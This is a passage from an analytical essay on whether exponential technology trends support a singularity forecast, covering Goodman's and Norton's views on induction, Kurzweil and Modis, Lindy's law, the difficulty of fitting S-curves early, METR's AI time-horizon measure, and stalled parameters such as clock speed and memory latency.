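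Transistor counts up to 2016 fit both "the count doubles every two years" and "the count doubles every two years until 2030 and then stays constant". The second rule looks artificial because it includes a date. Goodman argued that this depends on the vocabulary we start with, since someone who grew up with words like "grue" would need a date to define "green". His solution was to prefer "entrenched" terms, meaning those that people have often used in successful forecasts.

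That rules out grue, but it doesn't help when two ordinary descriptions suggest different futures. If a chip stays the same size, each doubling of the transistor count shrinks each transistor's width by a factor of about 1.4. The count alone doesn't suggest a limit, but the width can't keep shrinking forever. Nvidia's B200, from 2024, has two pieces of silicon, each with 104 billion transistors on about 800 square millimetres. That gives each transistor a square roughly 90 nanometres wide, and a silicon atom is about a fifth of a nanometre wide. On a flat chip, the count could double at most 17 more times before each transistor had less room than one atom. At one doubling every two years, that would take 34 years, and practical limits would come much sooner.

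The B200 is also a real example of Goodman's problem. The journalist John Markoff (2016) wrote that Moore's law seemed about to stall because transistors would soon consist of just handfuls of atoms. Whether it did stall depends on whether we count transistors per processor or per piece of silicon. Until recently most processors were single pieces, so the two counts were the same. The B200 joins two pieces into one processor with 208 billion transistors. Since the P100, the count per processor has doubled about every two years, as before, but the count per piece has doubled only about every three. Someone in 2016 could have forecast that either count would keep doubling every two years, and the record supported both forecasts equally well, but only the one for processors held.

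The physicist Theodore Modis, whose data Kurzweil used in his 2005 book, fits S-curves to trends that Kurzweil treats as exponential. Kurzweil replies that they disagree only about how long the curves take to level off. Fisher and Severini point out that the S-curve is no more a law than the exponential, since fitting one to past data assumes a ceiling without explaining it. Modis once expected internet use to level off at about 72 percent, but in the United States it has reached about 92 percent.

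The philosopher John Norton offers a way to choose between continuations in his material theory of induction, first published in 2003. Norton argues that facts about the subject justify an inductive inference, and that no general rule separates good inductions from bad ones. Some samples of the element bismuth melt at 271°C, and we can safely infer that all samples do because samples of a chemical element are generally alike in their physical properties. An inference of the same form fails for samples of wax that melt at 91°C, because "wax" covers many different mixtures.

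Chip makers' preparations support a short forecast of transistor counts. Companies develop new manufacturing processes years before they sell the first chips, and factories take years to build. If a company has already made working test chips with smaller transistors, ordered the machines and signed up customers, we have good reason to expect the next doubling. We have no comparable evidence for the tenth. Both forecasts use the same record of past growth, so a longer or smoother record would not make the tenth doubling as well supported as the next.

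One objection is that we also learned the licensing facts by induction. For example, we know that samples of an element are alike because chemists examined many of them. Norton accepts this and compares knowledge to an arch, in which the stones hold one another up. Whether or not this answers Hume, Norton's account provides a useful standard for forecasters, who should be able to name the facts that make a particular trend likely to last for a particular time.

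### Extrapolating without knowing the causes

After hearing Chalmers lecture on the singularity in New York in 2009, the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci wrote on his blog, Rationally Speaking, that extrapolation is a bad way to predict anything unless we understand the underlying causes, which he said we don't in the case of intelligence. One of his readers added that extrapolating the speeds of racing cyclists would lead us to expect them to break the sound barrier eventually. When Pigliucci raised the point after the lecture, Chalmers denied having used the word "extrapolation", but Pigliucci reports that the several colleagues he asked all remembered Chalmers using it several times.

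Chalmers's 2010 paper relies on Good's argument, not on a hardware trend. Muehlhauser (2012) also defends the possibility of an intelligence explosion without assuming that Moore's law will continue or that progress will be exponential. So Pigliucci's objection applies to Kurzweil's argument but not to Chalmers's or Muehlhauser's.

A pattern can support predictions even when its causes are unknown, so not knowing the causes of a technological trend isn't enough to reject Kurzweil's extrapolation of it. Babylonian astronomers predicted eclipses from cycles in their records without knowing anything about gravity. Popper explains that this was possible because the solar system is isolated by empty space and its motions repeat, so the conditions behind the cycles hardly change. The predictions depended on that stability, whether or not the Babylonians knew about it. Technology does not repeat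 itself, and it depends on prices, wars and laws as well as on physics. Someone who extrapolates a technological trend without knowing its causes has no way to tell whether the conditions behind it are changing.

### When one technology replaces another

Kurzweil accepts that every individual technology follows an S-curve and eventually stops improving, but he says computing per dollar has kept growing through several such endings. Computing moved from electromechanical calculators to relays, then to vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Each time a technology approached its limits, the pressure to find another grew, and the next one continued the improvement. Like Kurzweil, Fisher and Severini describe the result as a "cascade of S-curves" that adds up to exponential growth. This is the strongest inductive argument for the second premise, because the evidence includes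 recoveries from the kind of event that sceptics predict.

*The Singularity Isn't Near*, written by the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen with the computer scientist Mark Greaves as part of a public exchange in 2011, objected that Kurzweil's law is not a physical law but a claim that past rates of progress predict future ones, and that such claims can stop holding. Much of the article is about software, but this objection applies to hardware too. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* summarises the software part step by step.

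Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil Responds*, complained that Allen had not engaged with his 2005 book and argued that Allen had confused single technologies with the overall trend. Vacuum tubes stopped shrinking, but computing kept improving because transistors took over. Kurzweil defended the word "law" by comparing his law to the laws of thermodynamics, under which the behaviour of a gas is highly predictable even though nobody can predict the path of one molecule. Individual research projects are likewise unpredictable, he said, but so many compete that their combined result follows a smooth curve.

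In comparing technological progress to a gas, Kurzweil at least points to facts that could justify the induction, as Norton requires. A gas is predictable because it contains an enormous number of molecules that move almost independently, under conditions that experimenters can hold fixed. By contrast, only a few companies make the most advanced chips, and they have depended on a single Dutch firm, ASML, for the machines that print the finest patterns. They also followed the same road map for many years. If ASML or the road map failed, the errors would affect all of the companies instead of averaging out. Kurzweil is right that a regularity can be reliable without being a basic law of physics, but he hasn't shown that this one is reliable.

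A more general version of his argument, which circulated on an online forum in 2026, holds that listing bottlenecks tends to make the end of a trend look closer than it is. Some people expect a rising curve to keep rising, while others examine what is driving it and find limits, such as a shortage of training data or of room for more transistors. The second group is often right about the particular driver, but then something unexpected replaces it and the curve continues. This happens because obstacles are concrete and easy to list, while the ways around them may not exist yet. The drivers that people can name may also be products of something broader, such as the incentive to keep looking for solutions.

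This is a sensible correction to a real bias, but it leaves open how much weight to give the trend alone. Its proponents accept that some curves level off. Extrapolating a baby's early growth for ten years gives a child who weighs trillions of pounds, and nobody expects a new source of growth to sustain that trend.

The gaps between S-curves can also vary in length. Suppose each technology improves computing a thousandfold, which is about ten doublings, and then stops. If a successor takes over every 20 years, the average doubling time is two years. If one successor arrives 20 years late, those ten doublings take 40 years, and the average doubling time is four. Growth stays steadily exponential only if successors arrive on schedule. The pressure to find a successor makes people search harder, but it can't guarantee that one exists or will be affordable.

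Scott Alexander gives the example of aircraft in his May 2026 Astral Codex Ten essay, *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*. Propellers gave way to turbojets and then to faster engines, each taking over when the one before reached its limits. The speed record has stood at about 3,500 kilometres an hour since 1976, a gap of half a century, because nobody was willing to pay for the next step. People on the forum also argued about the AI winters, when funding and interest in AI collapsed, from about 1974 to 1980 and from 1987 to 2000. These winters are hard to see in a graph of chess programs' strength, so whether a gap appears at all can depend on the measure.

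The record of replacements is also short. Five technologies make four replacements, all successful. If we start with no idea of the success rate, Laplace's rule of succession gives a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) for another success after n successes in a row. For n = 4 that is 5/6, and the probability of three more successes in a row is only 5/8. These numbers are rough, because the rule treats the replacements as similar trials, but four successes seem to be weak evidence that replacements will keep succeeding.

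We also tend to remember the trends that kept rising and forget those that stalled. In the discussion of *Review of Kurzweil, The Singularity Is Near*, a reader responds to the complaint that Kurzweil cherry-picked his examples by asking for three counterexamples. Transport offers two possible ones. Concorde and the Blackbird, the spy plane that set the 1976 speed record, have both left service without faster successors.

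Past growth can mislead when a writer looks only at technologies that kept growing. If 1,000 technologies each have an even chance of stalling in any decade, about 31 will grow without interruption for five decades. Those 31 have perfect records, but their past growth is no evidence that they will keep growing, because each still has an even chance of stalling in the next decade.

But suppose that half of the 1,000 technologies have a 50 percent chance of stalling each decade and the other half have only a 10 percent chance. After five decades, about 16 of the first kind and 295 of the second are still growing. The survivors' average chance of stalling in the next decade is 12 percent, compared with 30 percent for a technology without a record. So a long record can be evidence of durability, even if somebody picked the technology because of that record. The evidence is stronger the more technologies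 differ in durability, and to measure that difference we would need to include the technologies that failed.

### Lindy's law

Alexander argues that when we know nothing about how durable a trend is, we should fall back on Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that a process will go on for about as long as it has already lasted. He asks readers to imagine walking past a geyser with a sign saying when it last erupted. An eruption within the next hour would be an amazing coincidence if the sign said 100,000 years ago, but likely if it said ten minutes ago.

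The rule follows from a short calculation, which the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott published in 1993. Let t be the age of a trend when we observe it and T its total lifetime, which we don't know. If we observe it at a random moment, the fraction of its life that has already passed, t/T, is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The trend ends within the next x years if T is at most t + x, which means that t/T is at least t/(t + x). The probability of this is

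P(ends within x years) = 1 − t/(t + x) = x/(t + x).

For the ten-minute geyser, the chance of an eruption within an hour is 60/70, or 86 percent. Alexander dates the current era of AI progress from 2019, which makes t = 7 in 2026. The chance that the trend ends within two years is then 2/9, or 22 percent, as he says. Setting x equal to t gives one half, so the median remaining lifetime equals the age. Alexander first states the rule in terms of the average, but the average is infinite because the formula gives such a high chance of extremely long lifetimes.

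In this calculation, a trend ends when it either speeds up or slows down. The 22 percent therefore includes the chance of the kind of acceleration that the singularity argument depends on. If the trend instead lasts another seven years, it continues at the same rate, and we have learned nothing about whether AI will speed up its own progress.

The formula assumes that the observer arrives at a random moment, which is a hard condition to meet. A wedding guest who applied it an hour after the ceremony would give the marriage an even chance of ending within the next hour. That estimate is wrong because the guest was invited to see the marriage begin. People don't discover AI trends at random moments either, because they start to argue about a curve once it has become impressive or once they think it is about to bend. It's hard to say which way this distorts the estimate.

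The formula also assumes that we have no idea how long such things usually last. If we do know, we can infer more from a thing's age than the formula allows for. For example, the formula would give a healthy newborn poor odds of surviving the week and a hundred-year-old an even chance of reaching 200. It has a similar problem with transistor counts, which had been growing for 67 years by 2026 if we start in 1959, as Moore did. The formula gives that trend about a two-in-three chance of lasting another 32 years, but by then, at the old pace, transistors on a flat chip would be down to the size of an atom. The growth could last that long only if manufacturers stacked transistors in layers or combined more pieces of silicon, and we can't infer from the trend's age whether they can.

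Alexander says the best way to predict how long a trend will last is to understand the process behind it. He would use Lindy's law only for what remains mysterious, and he admits he doesn't know what his assumed distribution would mean for AI. Forecasters know a good deal about data centre construction and chip costs, but much less about why larger models work better.

Even in complete ignorance, we have to decide when the trend began. If we start in 2012, when neural networks began to win image-recognition contests, the chance that it ends within two years falls from 22 to 12.5 percent. If we start with the reasoning models of late 2024, which work through a problem at length before they answer, the chance rises to more than half. Goodman's problem also applies, because we have to choose which process to extend. Humans have been the most intelligent species on Earth for about 300,000 years.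 By the same formula, the chance that this will end by 2045 is about 1 in 16,000. We shouldn't take that number seriously, but the formula gives us no reason to prefer the seven-year trend.

Alexander uses Lindy's law mainly to shift the burden of proof. He argues that people who claim AI will level off before it becomes dangerous should either present a model of the process or explain why they reject the law as a default. This is a fair demand on anyone who only says that all exponentials end, and he lists several forecasters who announced a levelling-off far too early. But the default is as much a problem for anyone who expects a singularity by 2045 without a model of AI progress, because it gives a trend that is seven years old in 2026 a 27 percent chance of continuing unchanged until then.

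## Why early data cannot show where growth will stop

The most common objection to the second premise is that every exponential eventually turns into an S-curve. Growth uses something up, such as land, customers or people who haven't yet caught a disease, and it slows as that runs out. *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (Modis, 2012) notes that Kurzweil accepts this but expects his own curves to level off only after the singularity, when the slowdown will no longer matter.

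The objection that exponential growth eventually ends is true, but it is weak without a date. If computing per dollar grows another trillionfold before it stops, it will still have passed the threshold Kurzweil set in 2005. His critics need to show that growth will stop below that threshold. The usual method is to fit an S-curve to the data so far and see where it levels off, but this rarely works until most of the growth is over.

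### How an S-curve departs from its exponential

The simplest S-curve is the logistic curve. If y is the level, k the initial growth rate and L the ceiling, it follows

y′ = k·y·(1 − y/L).

The last factor is the damping. It is close to 1 while y is small and shrinks to zero as y approaches L. The solution is

y = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀))),

where t₀ is the inflection point. There y has reached half the ceiling, and the yearly increase is at its largest.

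Long before t₀, the curve is almost the same as the exponential E = L·e^(k(t − t₀)). Writing y in terms of E gives y = E/(1 + E/L), and therefore y/E = 1 − y/L. The shortfall, as a fraction of the exponential, is

(E − y)/E = y/L.

A logistic curve follows an exponential early on, then falls below it by a percentage equal to the share of the ceiling it has reached. It is 1 percent below the exponential at 1 percent of the ceiling, 10 percent below at 10 percent, and 50 percent below at the inflection point, halfway to the ceiling.

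Suppose a technology doubles every two years at first. About 13 years before the inflection point, it is at 1 percent of its ceiling and still has hundredfold growth ahead of it. Detecting the ceiling at that stage means detecting a 1 percent gap between the data and an exponential. This is even harder in practice, because forecasters have to estimate the exponential's growth rate and starting level from the same data, and fitting a slightly slower exponential can remove most of the gap.

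### What one wrong reading does

Three exact readings at equal intervals are enough to determine a logistic curve. Prasse, Achterberg and Van Mieghem (2020), in *Fundamental Limits of Predicting Epidemic Outbreaks*, give the formula. For readings y₁, y₂ and y₃, the ceiling is

L = y₁ + (y₂ − y₁)² / (y₂·Φ), where Φ = y₂/y₃ − y₁/y₂.

Φ measures how much growth slowed from the first interval to the second. It is zero for an exponential and very small for a logistic curve in its early stages. Since the formula divides by Φ, a small error in a reading can cause a huge error in the estimated ceiling.

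Take a quantity with a true ceiling of 1,000 that doubles every year at first. Readings two years apart give 3.9, 15.4, 58.8, 200, 500 and 800. Any three in a row give a ceiling of 1,000, apart from rounding. Now let the latest of the three be wrong by 5 percent:

| Latest true reading | Ceiling if it is 5% too low | Ceiling if it is 5% too high |
|---|---|---|
| 58.8 | 387 | none |
| 200 | 683 | 1,742 |
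| 500 | 844 | 1,206 |
| 800 | 898 | 1,122 |

In the first row, the high reading makes growth seem to speed up, and no logistic curve fits. The same small error can therefore make a seventeenfold increase look like a sevenfold one or like unlimited growth. The estimate comes within about 20 percent of the true value only at the inflection point, when just one doubling is left.

More readings help if their errors are independent, but a handful isn't enough. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) reports 500 trials, each estimating the ceiling of a logistic curve from five noisy points in its first half. The true ceiling was 1. The estimates averaged 0.88, or 1.04 with the true growth rate supplied, but single trials were far less certain, and the method had ruled out any ceiling above 2 from the start. Someone forecasting a technology has only one trial and no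 such limit on the ceiling.

A curve can fit past data closely and still give an unreliable forecast. *Asymptotic estimates of SARS-CoV-2 infection counts* fits logistic curves to early French Covid-19 data and finds that the extrapolations depend heavily on the last data point, even though R², a common measure of fit on which 1 is perfect, was above 0.99 every time.

All this assumes that the curve is logistic. Sandberg and colleagues also describe S-curves with no damping until they reach half their ceiling. Up to then they are pure exponentials, so curves with ceilings of 1, 2 and 5 are identical until the lowest begins to bend. Even unlimited, perfect data from that stretch would not identify the ceiling. The LessWrong essay *why sigmoids are so hard to predict* gives the example of a new technology whose first buyers are enthusiasts. If everyone else behaves differently, early sales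 contain no information about how many of the others will buy it. The essay recommends looking for whatever would cause the damping, such as the limited number of people a disease can infect.

Sandberg and colleagues find that early S-curve fits tend to put the inflection point too close to the present and the ceiling too low, at about twice the current level. In their example, the geologist M. King Hubbert forecast in 1956 that world oil production would peak between 1985 and 2000. Many others have since announced that the peak was imminent, but production has kept rising.

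### An epidemic with good data

Epidemics are well suited to forecasting where growth will stop, because the size of the population limits how many people can be infected and health ministries publish daily figures. In *The turning point and end of an expanding epidemic*, Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020) fitted a model to Spain's Covid-19 cases up to 29 March 2020, eighteen days after schools closed. The model divided people into those who could catch the disease, those confined at home, those infected, and those who had recovered or died.

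The model matched the past closely, but its 95 percent range included both a flattening curve and continued exponential growth. Only 26 percent of the coefficient values that fitted the data led to a peak. With the rest, confinement slowed the epidemic without stopping it. The epidemic peaked around 18 April, which doesn't refute the forecast, since things with a 26 percent chance often happen. Spain had also closed all non-essential businesses on 30 March, one day after the data ended, and no curve fitted to the earlier cases could have included that decision.

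Spain's curve was already bending by late March, but the model produces such a bend both when an epidemic is about to shrink and when it is settling into slower exponential growth. Better data would not have solved this problem, because the range of possible futures still widened quickly when Castro and colleagues fitted the model to error-free, complete data that it had generated.

Moore's law likewise slowed in the 1970s, then followed another exponential for decades. At the time, the slowdown could have been a sign of an approaching ceiling.

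Logistic forecasts of epidemics sometimes succeed. *Forecasting the final disease size* reports that a simple logistic model correctly predicted that the West African Ebola outbreak of 2013–2016 would slow down. But when *Is West Africa Approaching a Catastrophic Phase* applied the model to Sierra Leone and Guinea in 2014, the estimated final size kept rising as new cases came in. *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation* studied Zika in Brazil and found that the estimated final size stabilized only once the data extended slightly past the turning point.

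### Modis's limit

Modis tries to use S-curves to argue against the singularity. Kurzweil often writes about the "knee" of an exponential, which Modis reinterprets as the point when a process that still looks exponential begins to seriously affect society. Modis then asks how much growth can be left at that point.

He argues that a process that still looks exponential can't be much beyond 13 percent of its ceiling, because by then the exponential is 15 percent above the S-curve and easy to tell apart from it. (This gap is slightly larger than in the formula above because he measures it against the S-curve.) He also argues that a process below about 10 percent of its ceiling can't yet matter much, and compares it to a young tree that a rabbit can still eat. For American oil, world population and transistor counts, he places the knees at 7, 8 and 12.5 percent of the ceiling. He concludes that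 growth after the knee is at most fourteenfold, or about one order of magnitude, which he considers too little to be alarming.

The first part of the argument gives a minimum for future growth, since a process at 13 percent of its ceiling or less has at least a sevenfold increase to come. The maximum depends entirely on the second part, which is weak. Whether computers affect society depends on what they can do now, not on how close they are to a ceiling they may reach decades later. The transistor example is also circular, because Modis gets 12.5 percent by accepting Moore's expectation of three more doublings, which would multiply the count by eight.

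That expectation was too low. Intel's Poulson processor, the newest chip Modis considered, had 3.1 billion transistors, so an eightfold increase would have ended at about 25 billion. Each of the two pieces of silicon in Nvidia's B200 has about four times that number. The B200 is a graphics processor and Poulson was not, but AI companies train their systems on graphics processors.

American oil production has also departed from its S-curve. On a logistic curve, annual production falls once cumulative production passes the midpoint, but shale drilling has raised annual production to record levels since 2018.

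Modis's evidence from the American economy has also held up poorly so far. He fitted both an exponential and a logistic curve to real GDP since the late 1920s. The logistic fit better, with a chi-squared of 1,112 against 3,250 for the exponential. He concluded that the economy had almost reached the midpoint of its S-curve and that growth would slow from 2013 onward. Past the midpoint, the economy would add less output each year than the year before. But American GDP has grown by roughly 2 to 3 percent in most years since then, apart from the pandemic, so the amount added each year has generally risen. Modis was right that a single exponential fits the record badly, because growth was faster in the middle of the twentieth century. But a change in the growth rate doesn't show that output has a ceiling, let alone one at twice its 2013 level.

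His own fits to world population illustrate how unreliable such ceilings are. With data from 1900 to 2009, he gets a curve that levels off this century at no more than about 10 billion people. With data at 50-year intervals since the time of Christ, he gets a ceiling of 1.75 trillion in the year 2700. He estimates that the second figure could be off by up to 75 percent either way, but the two ceilings differ by a factor of at least 175.

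Modis has had successes too. Using data up to 1988, when some forecasts of AIDS were catastrophic, he predicted that it would level off at 2.3 percent of American deaths, and the figures up to 1998 matched his forecast. He also extrapolated a list of milestones in the history of the universe, and his logistic fit did better than the exponential he was arguing against. The exponential fit put new milestones in 2009, 2015 and 2018, then one every six days by 2022 and infinite change within another year. The logistic fit put the next one in 2033. The failure of the exponential rules out that particular curve, but many slower curves would have passed the same test.

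### A ceiling for AI

A recent dispute about AI allows a cleaner test, because the forecasters published a curve and new data followed within weeks. The dispute concerns a measure devised by METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a research organisation that tests AI systems.

METR gives each system a set of tasks, mostly in software, that people with the relevant skills have also done against the clock. The original set had 170. A system's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. To estimate it, METR fits

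p = σ(β·(log h − log t)), with σ(x) = eˣ/(1 + eˣ),

where p is the chance of success, t the time a person needs, h the horizon and β how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) compares this to item-response theory, the statistics of exam questions, with human time as the scale of difficulty. Unlike a percentage score, a horizon has no built-in maximum, so it can in principle grow exponentially. Whether it measures capability evenly is a separate question.

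METR's first report on the measure, in 2025, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), which uses a revised set of tasks, put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. The horizon was about 4 minutes for GPT-4 (released in March 2023), 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. A correction in March 2026 lowered the recent values by up to 20 percent. Later estimates of the doubling time, including one in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), are around four months.

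*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, February 2026) challenged the exponential trend by fitting a logistic curve to METR's original data. The data covered the 15 systems that had led the field, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point fell on 6 June 2025, which had already passed, whereas METR's own logistic fit had put it far in the future.

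They also tried a model with two components. One is the ability of the basic language model. The other is the gain from reasoning, which companies began to train explicitly in 2024. The two multiply each other, and each can follow a logistic curve, an exponential or a spline, which is a flexible curve made of joined pieces. Here are the mean squared errors of the fits, in minutes squared:

| Model | Error |
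|---|---|
| One logistic curve | 27.37 |
| Two logistic components | 203.69 |
| METR's exponential | 339.93 |
| Two spline components | 511.80 |
| Two exponential components | 2,874.67 |

The single logistic curve typically misses by about 5 minutes, and METR's exponential by about 18. But this comparison is biased towards the logistic, because Ge and colleagues chose its coefficients to minimise this error. METR instead minimised errors in the logarithm of the horizon, so that being wrong by a factor of two counts equally for a weak system and a strong one. The logistic also has three coefficients to adjust, one more than the exponential.

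Ge and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They warn that all the errors are in-sample, since they test each curve on the data used to fit it, and that the different methods make the comparison unfair. They call continued exponential growth plausible and say that levelling off deserves equal attention.

Newer models soon exceeded the ceiling implied by the single logistic curve. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. GPT-5 had a horizon of 214 minutes two months after the supposed inflection, so the ceiling could hardly have been above about seven hours. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in the same month as the paper, reached about 12 hours. METR then estimated a horizon of "at least 16 hours" for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which it evaluated in March. METR's original trend was also too low, since doubling every seven months from GPT-5's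 horizon would have given only about seven hours by March.

These results show that the fitted ceiling was wrong, but not that there is no ceiling. If horizons follow a logistic curve with a ceiling a hundred times higher than today's level, they are now only 1 percent below an exponential, a gap too small for measurements of this kind to detect. METR also regards values above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks, and it described the figures it published in June for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as not robust. If horizons began to level off now, the chart might not show it for some time.

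The two-component model is harder to dismiss. It puts the inflection point for basic ability in November 2024 and for reasoning in June 2026. It stays close to METR's exponential, which doubles every seven months, until about July 2026 and then levels off. The early-2026 readings were above both curves. But the model reflects a more interesting idea, that an apparent exponential may consist of several technologies that each reach a limit.

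Ge and colleagues support it with a theorem. Take k logistic curves, each with a ceiling of 1, whose inflection points are a time α apart, and multiply them. With time x measured in suitable units and α at least 2, the product grows like e^(kx) before the first curve begins to level off. Between the first inflection and the last, it is roughly

exp(−(α/2)·(k − x/α)²).

The growth rate of this expression is k − x/α, which falls steadily as one technology after another is exhausted. After the last inflection point, the product stays between ¼ and 1, so it can at most quadruple.

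This is Kurzweil's cascade of S-curves with a last member. But the forecast depends on the number of technologies, which the theorem takes as given. The early part of the curve can't show whether reasoning is the final technology or the second of ten, and Ge and colleagues say that only knowledge of the field can. In their theorem, growth also slows throughout the middle period, whereas METR's doubling time became shorter. Technologies that differ in strength or speed could produce an acceleration before a plateau, so the shorter doubling time doesn't disprove the general idea, but it gives no sign that the plateau is near.

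### Solar power and birth rates

In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander lists S-curves that people announced too early. The Wharton team's curve comes first, and the solar power forecasts in the International Energy Agency's annual *World Energy Outlook* come second. A chart by the energy researcher Auke Hoekstra compares successive editions with what happened. Edition after edition showed annual additions of solar capacity levelling off or even falling, but the additions kept growing. The agency presents its projections as scenarios that follow from particular policies, not as forecasts. That is a fair defence of any one edition, but it is less convincing for a long series, because the scenarios repeatedly left out much of the effect of new policies and cheaper panels.

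Alexander gives third place to the United Nations' projections for countries with falling birth rates, and describes a chart in which each new projection levels off soon after the data end, while the actual rate keeps falling. Everyone knows that a birth rate can't go below zero and that the decline must stop somewhere above that, but this didn't tell the forecasters when it would stop. Alexander chose these cases because the forecasts failed, so they don't show how often such forecasts fail in general. South Korea's birth rate may have stopped falling in 2025, but those of Chile and Colombia are still falling.

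## Flat parameters and bottlenecks

Even if computing power keeps doubling for decades, a singularity may also depend on things that don't double. The third premise of the trend argument is that none of these will be an obstacle. Kurzweil defends it by pointing to other exponential trends, in memory, communications and DNA sequencing. But these technologies all handle information, and he picked them to show fast growth. A fairer test would cover as many technologies as possible, including unremarkable ones.

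### How fast technologies improve

In *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance*, Magee, Basnet and colleagues (2014) found that an exponential fits the record well for each of the 28 technologies they studied. An exponential can have a tiny growth rate, so a good fit doesn't by itself show the rapid progress Kurzweil predicts. *Functional performance improvement data and patent sets for 30 technology domains* (Triulzi and Magee, 2020) gives the rates for these 28 technologies and two more. The table shows eight of these rates, which assume continuous compounding, so the doubling time is 0.693 divided by the rate.

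| Technology | Measure | Rate per year | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optical telecommunication | bandwidth times distance, per dollar | 65% | 1.1 |
| Integrated circuits | transistors per chip | 36% | 1.9 |
| Genome sequencing | base pairs per dollar | 29% | 2.4 |
| Passenger aircraft | passengers times speed | 12% | 5.7 |
| Solar panels | watts per dollar | 9.5% | 7.3 |
| Batteries | energy per kilogram | 7% | 10 |
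| Electric motors | power per kilogram | 3.1% | 22 |
| Hybrid corn | bushels per acre | 1.2% | 58 |

In twenty years at these rates, the number of transistors on a chip would grow about 1,400-fold, the energy stored per kilogram of battery would grow fourfold, and the power per kilogram of electric motor would nearly double. Thirteen of the thirty technologies doubled at least once every three years. Most of the thirteen handle information or scan the body, and none is an engine, motor, battery or vehicle.

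These thirty are probably not typical. The researchers looked for technologies with long runs of published data, and people are more likely to collect such data for things that improve. They also fitted the curves only to record-breaking values. A technology that stalls sets no new records, so the stall adds no points to the fit and can't lower the rate. But slow technologies sometimes speed up. The solar series ends in 2009, and over the next decade panels became roughly 90 percent cheaper, a rate of about 23 percent a year.

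In *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020) sorted almost all American patents into 1,757 technologies so that they could cover those nobody had measured. They used the position of each technology's patents in the citation network to estimate how fast it improves. The average rate was about 19 percent a year, but more than 60 percent of the technologies improved by less than 12.5 percent a year. Only 201 of them, or 11 percent, improved faster than 36.5 percent a year, which the researchers took as the rate for integrated circuits. MIT News' *A comprehensive study of technological change* reports that the rates in the version published in 2021 run from 2 percent, for removing hair and wrinkles, to 216 percent, for a class of systems that exchange information. Most of the fastest-improving technologies are software and algorithms.

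The individual estimates are rough. For nine of the thirty technologies with a measured rate, the estimate from patents is more than double or less than half that rate. The overall pattern is more trustworthy, and it makes the third premise look risky. If a project needed ten technologies drawn at random from this distribution, the chance that all ten improve by more than 12.5 percent a year would be about 1 in 10,000. But engineers build on fast-improving technologies wherever they can, so the risk depends on which slow ones they can't avoid.

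### Parameters that stalled

A technology can also stall in one respect while it improves in others. *CPU DB*, by Danowitz, Kelley and colleagues, covers 790 processors, starting with Intel's first microprocessor in 1971. That chip's clock speed, the number of steps it took per second, was up to 740 kilohertz. By late 2004 a Pentium 4 ran at 3.8 gigahertz, so clock speeds had doubled about every 2.7 years. At that pace they would have passed 1,000 gigahertz by 2026, but the fastest desktop processors reach only about 6 gigahertz.

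Heat stopped clock speeds from growing. The power that a transistor uses is proportional to C·V²·f, where C is its capacitance, V the voltage and f the clock speed. In 1974 Robert Dennard, an engineer at IBM, worked out that engineers could shrink every dimension and the voltage by the same factor, say 1.4, without increasing the heat per square millimetre. Capacitance falls by a factor of 1.4, V² halves, and the clock can run 1.4 times faster, so each transistor uses half as much power in half the area. Engineers call this Dennard scaling. According to The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026), it ended because voltage was hard to push below one volt and an insulating layer inside the transistor leaked too much current once it was less than seven atoms thick. With the voltage stuck, another round of shrinking and speeding up would double the heat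 per square millimetre.

Danowitz and colleagues date the stagnation to about 2000, and The Shape of Code dates it to 2007. Transistors kept shrinking and transistor counts kept growing after both dates, so someone who looked only at Moore's law would not have noticed the stagnation.

Memory shows a similar split. From 1999 to 2017 the capacity of a standard memory chip grew about 128-fold, but its latency, the delay before it delivers data, fell by only 30 percent, according to *A Modern Primer on Processing in Memory* (2020). *AI and Memory Wall* (Gholami, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reports that over twenty years the peak arithmetic speed of processors rose 60,000-fold, while memory bandwidth, the amount of data memory can deliver per second, rose 100-fold and the bandwidth of the connections between chips rose 30-fold. None of these three rates of improvement is flat in the everyday sense,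 since even the slowest was about 18 percent a year, but the ratio between two exponentials with different growth rates also changes exponentially.

The computer scientists William Wulf and Sally McKee predicted the consequences in 1995 and called the problem the memory wall. Suppose a processor finds 80 percent of its data in a small, fast store on the chip and fetches the other 20 percent from main memory. If each fetch takes more than five clock cycles, fetching averages more than one cycle per operation, and a faster processor only spends more cycles waiting. In practice a fetch takes hundreds of cycles, as *Reducing DRAM Latency at Low Cost by Exploiting Heterogeneity* (2016) notes, and many memory-intensive programs spend more than half their time waiting.

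The same work shows that physics was only partly responsible. Over eleven years the cost of a bit of memory fell 16-fold while latency fell by less than a third, because manufacturers gave up most of the possible gain in latency to make memory cheaper. Low-latency chips exist, but they cost more. So a flat parameter may reflect what customers will pay for, and it could start to improve if enough customers wanted that.

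Aircraft speed is flat for both kinds of reason. The Boeing 707, which entered airline service in 1958, cruised slightly faster than most of today's airliners. Drag rises steeply near the speed of sound, and Concorde, which flew at twice that speed, burned too much fuel per passenger to compete. The aircraft figure in the table above doesn't show this, because it multiplies speed by the number of passengers and the series ends in 1975. By that measure, a larger plane at the same speed counts as progress, which is reasonable for an airline even though the trip takes just as long.

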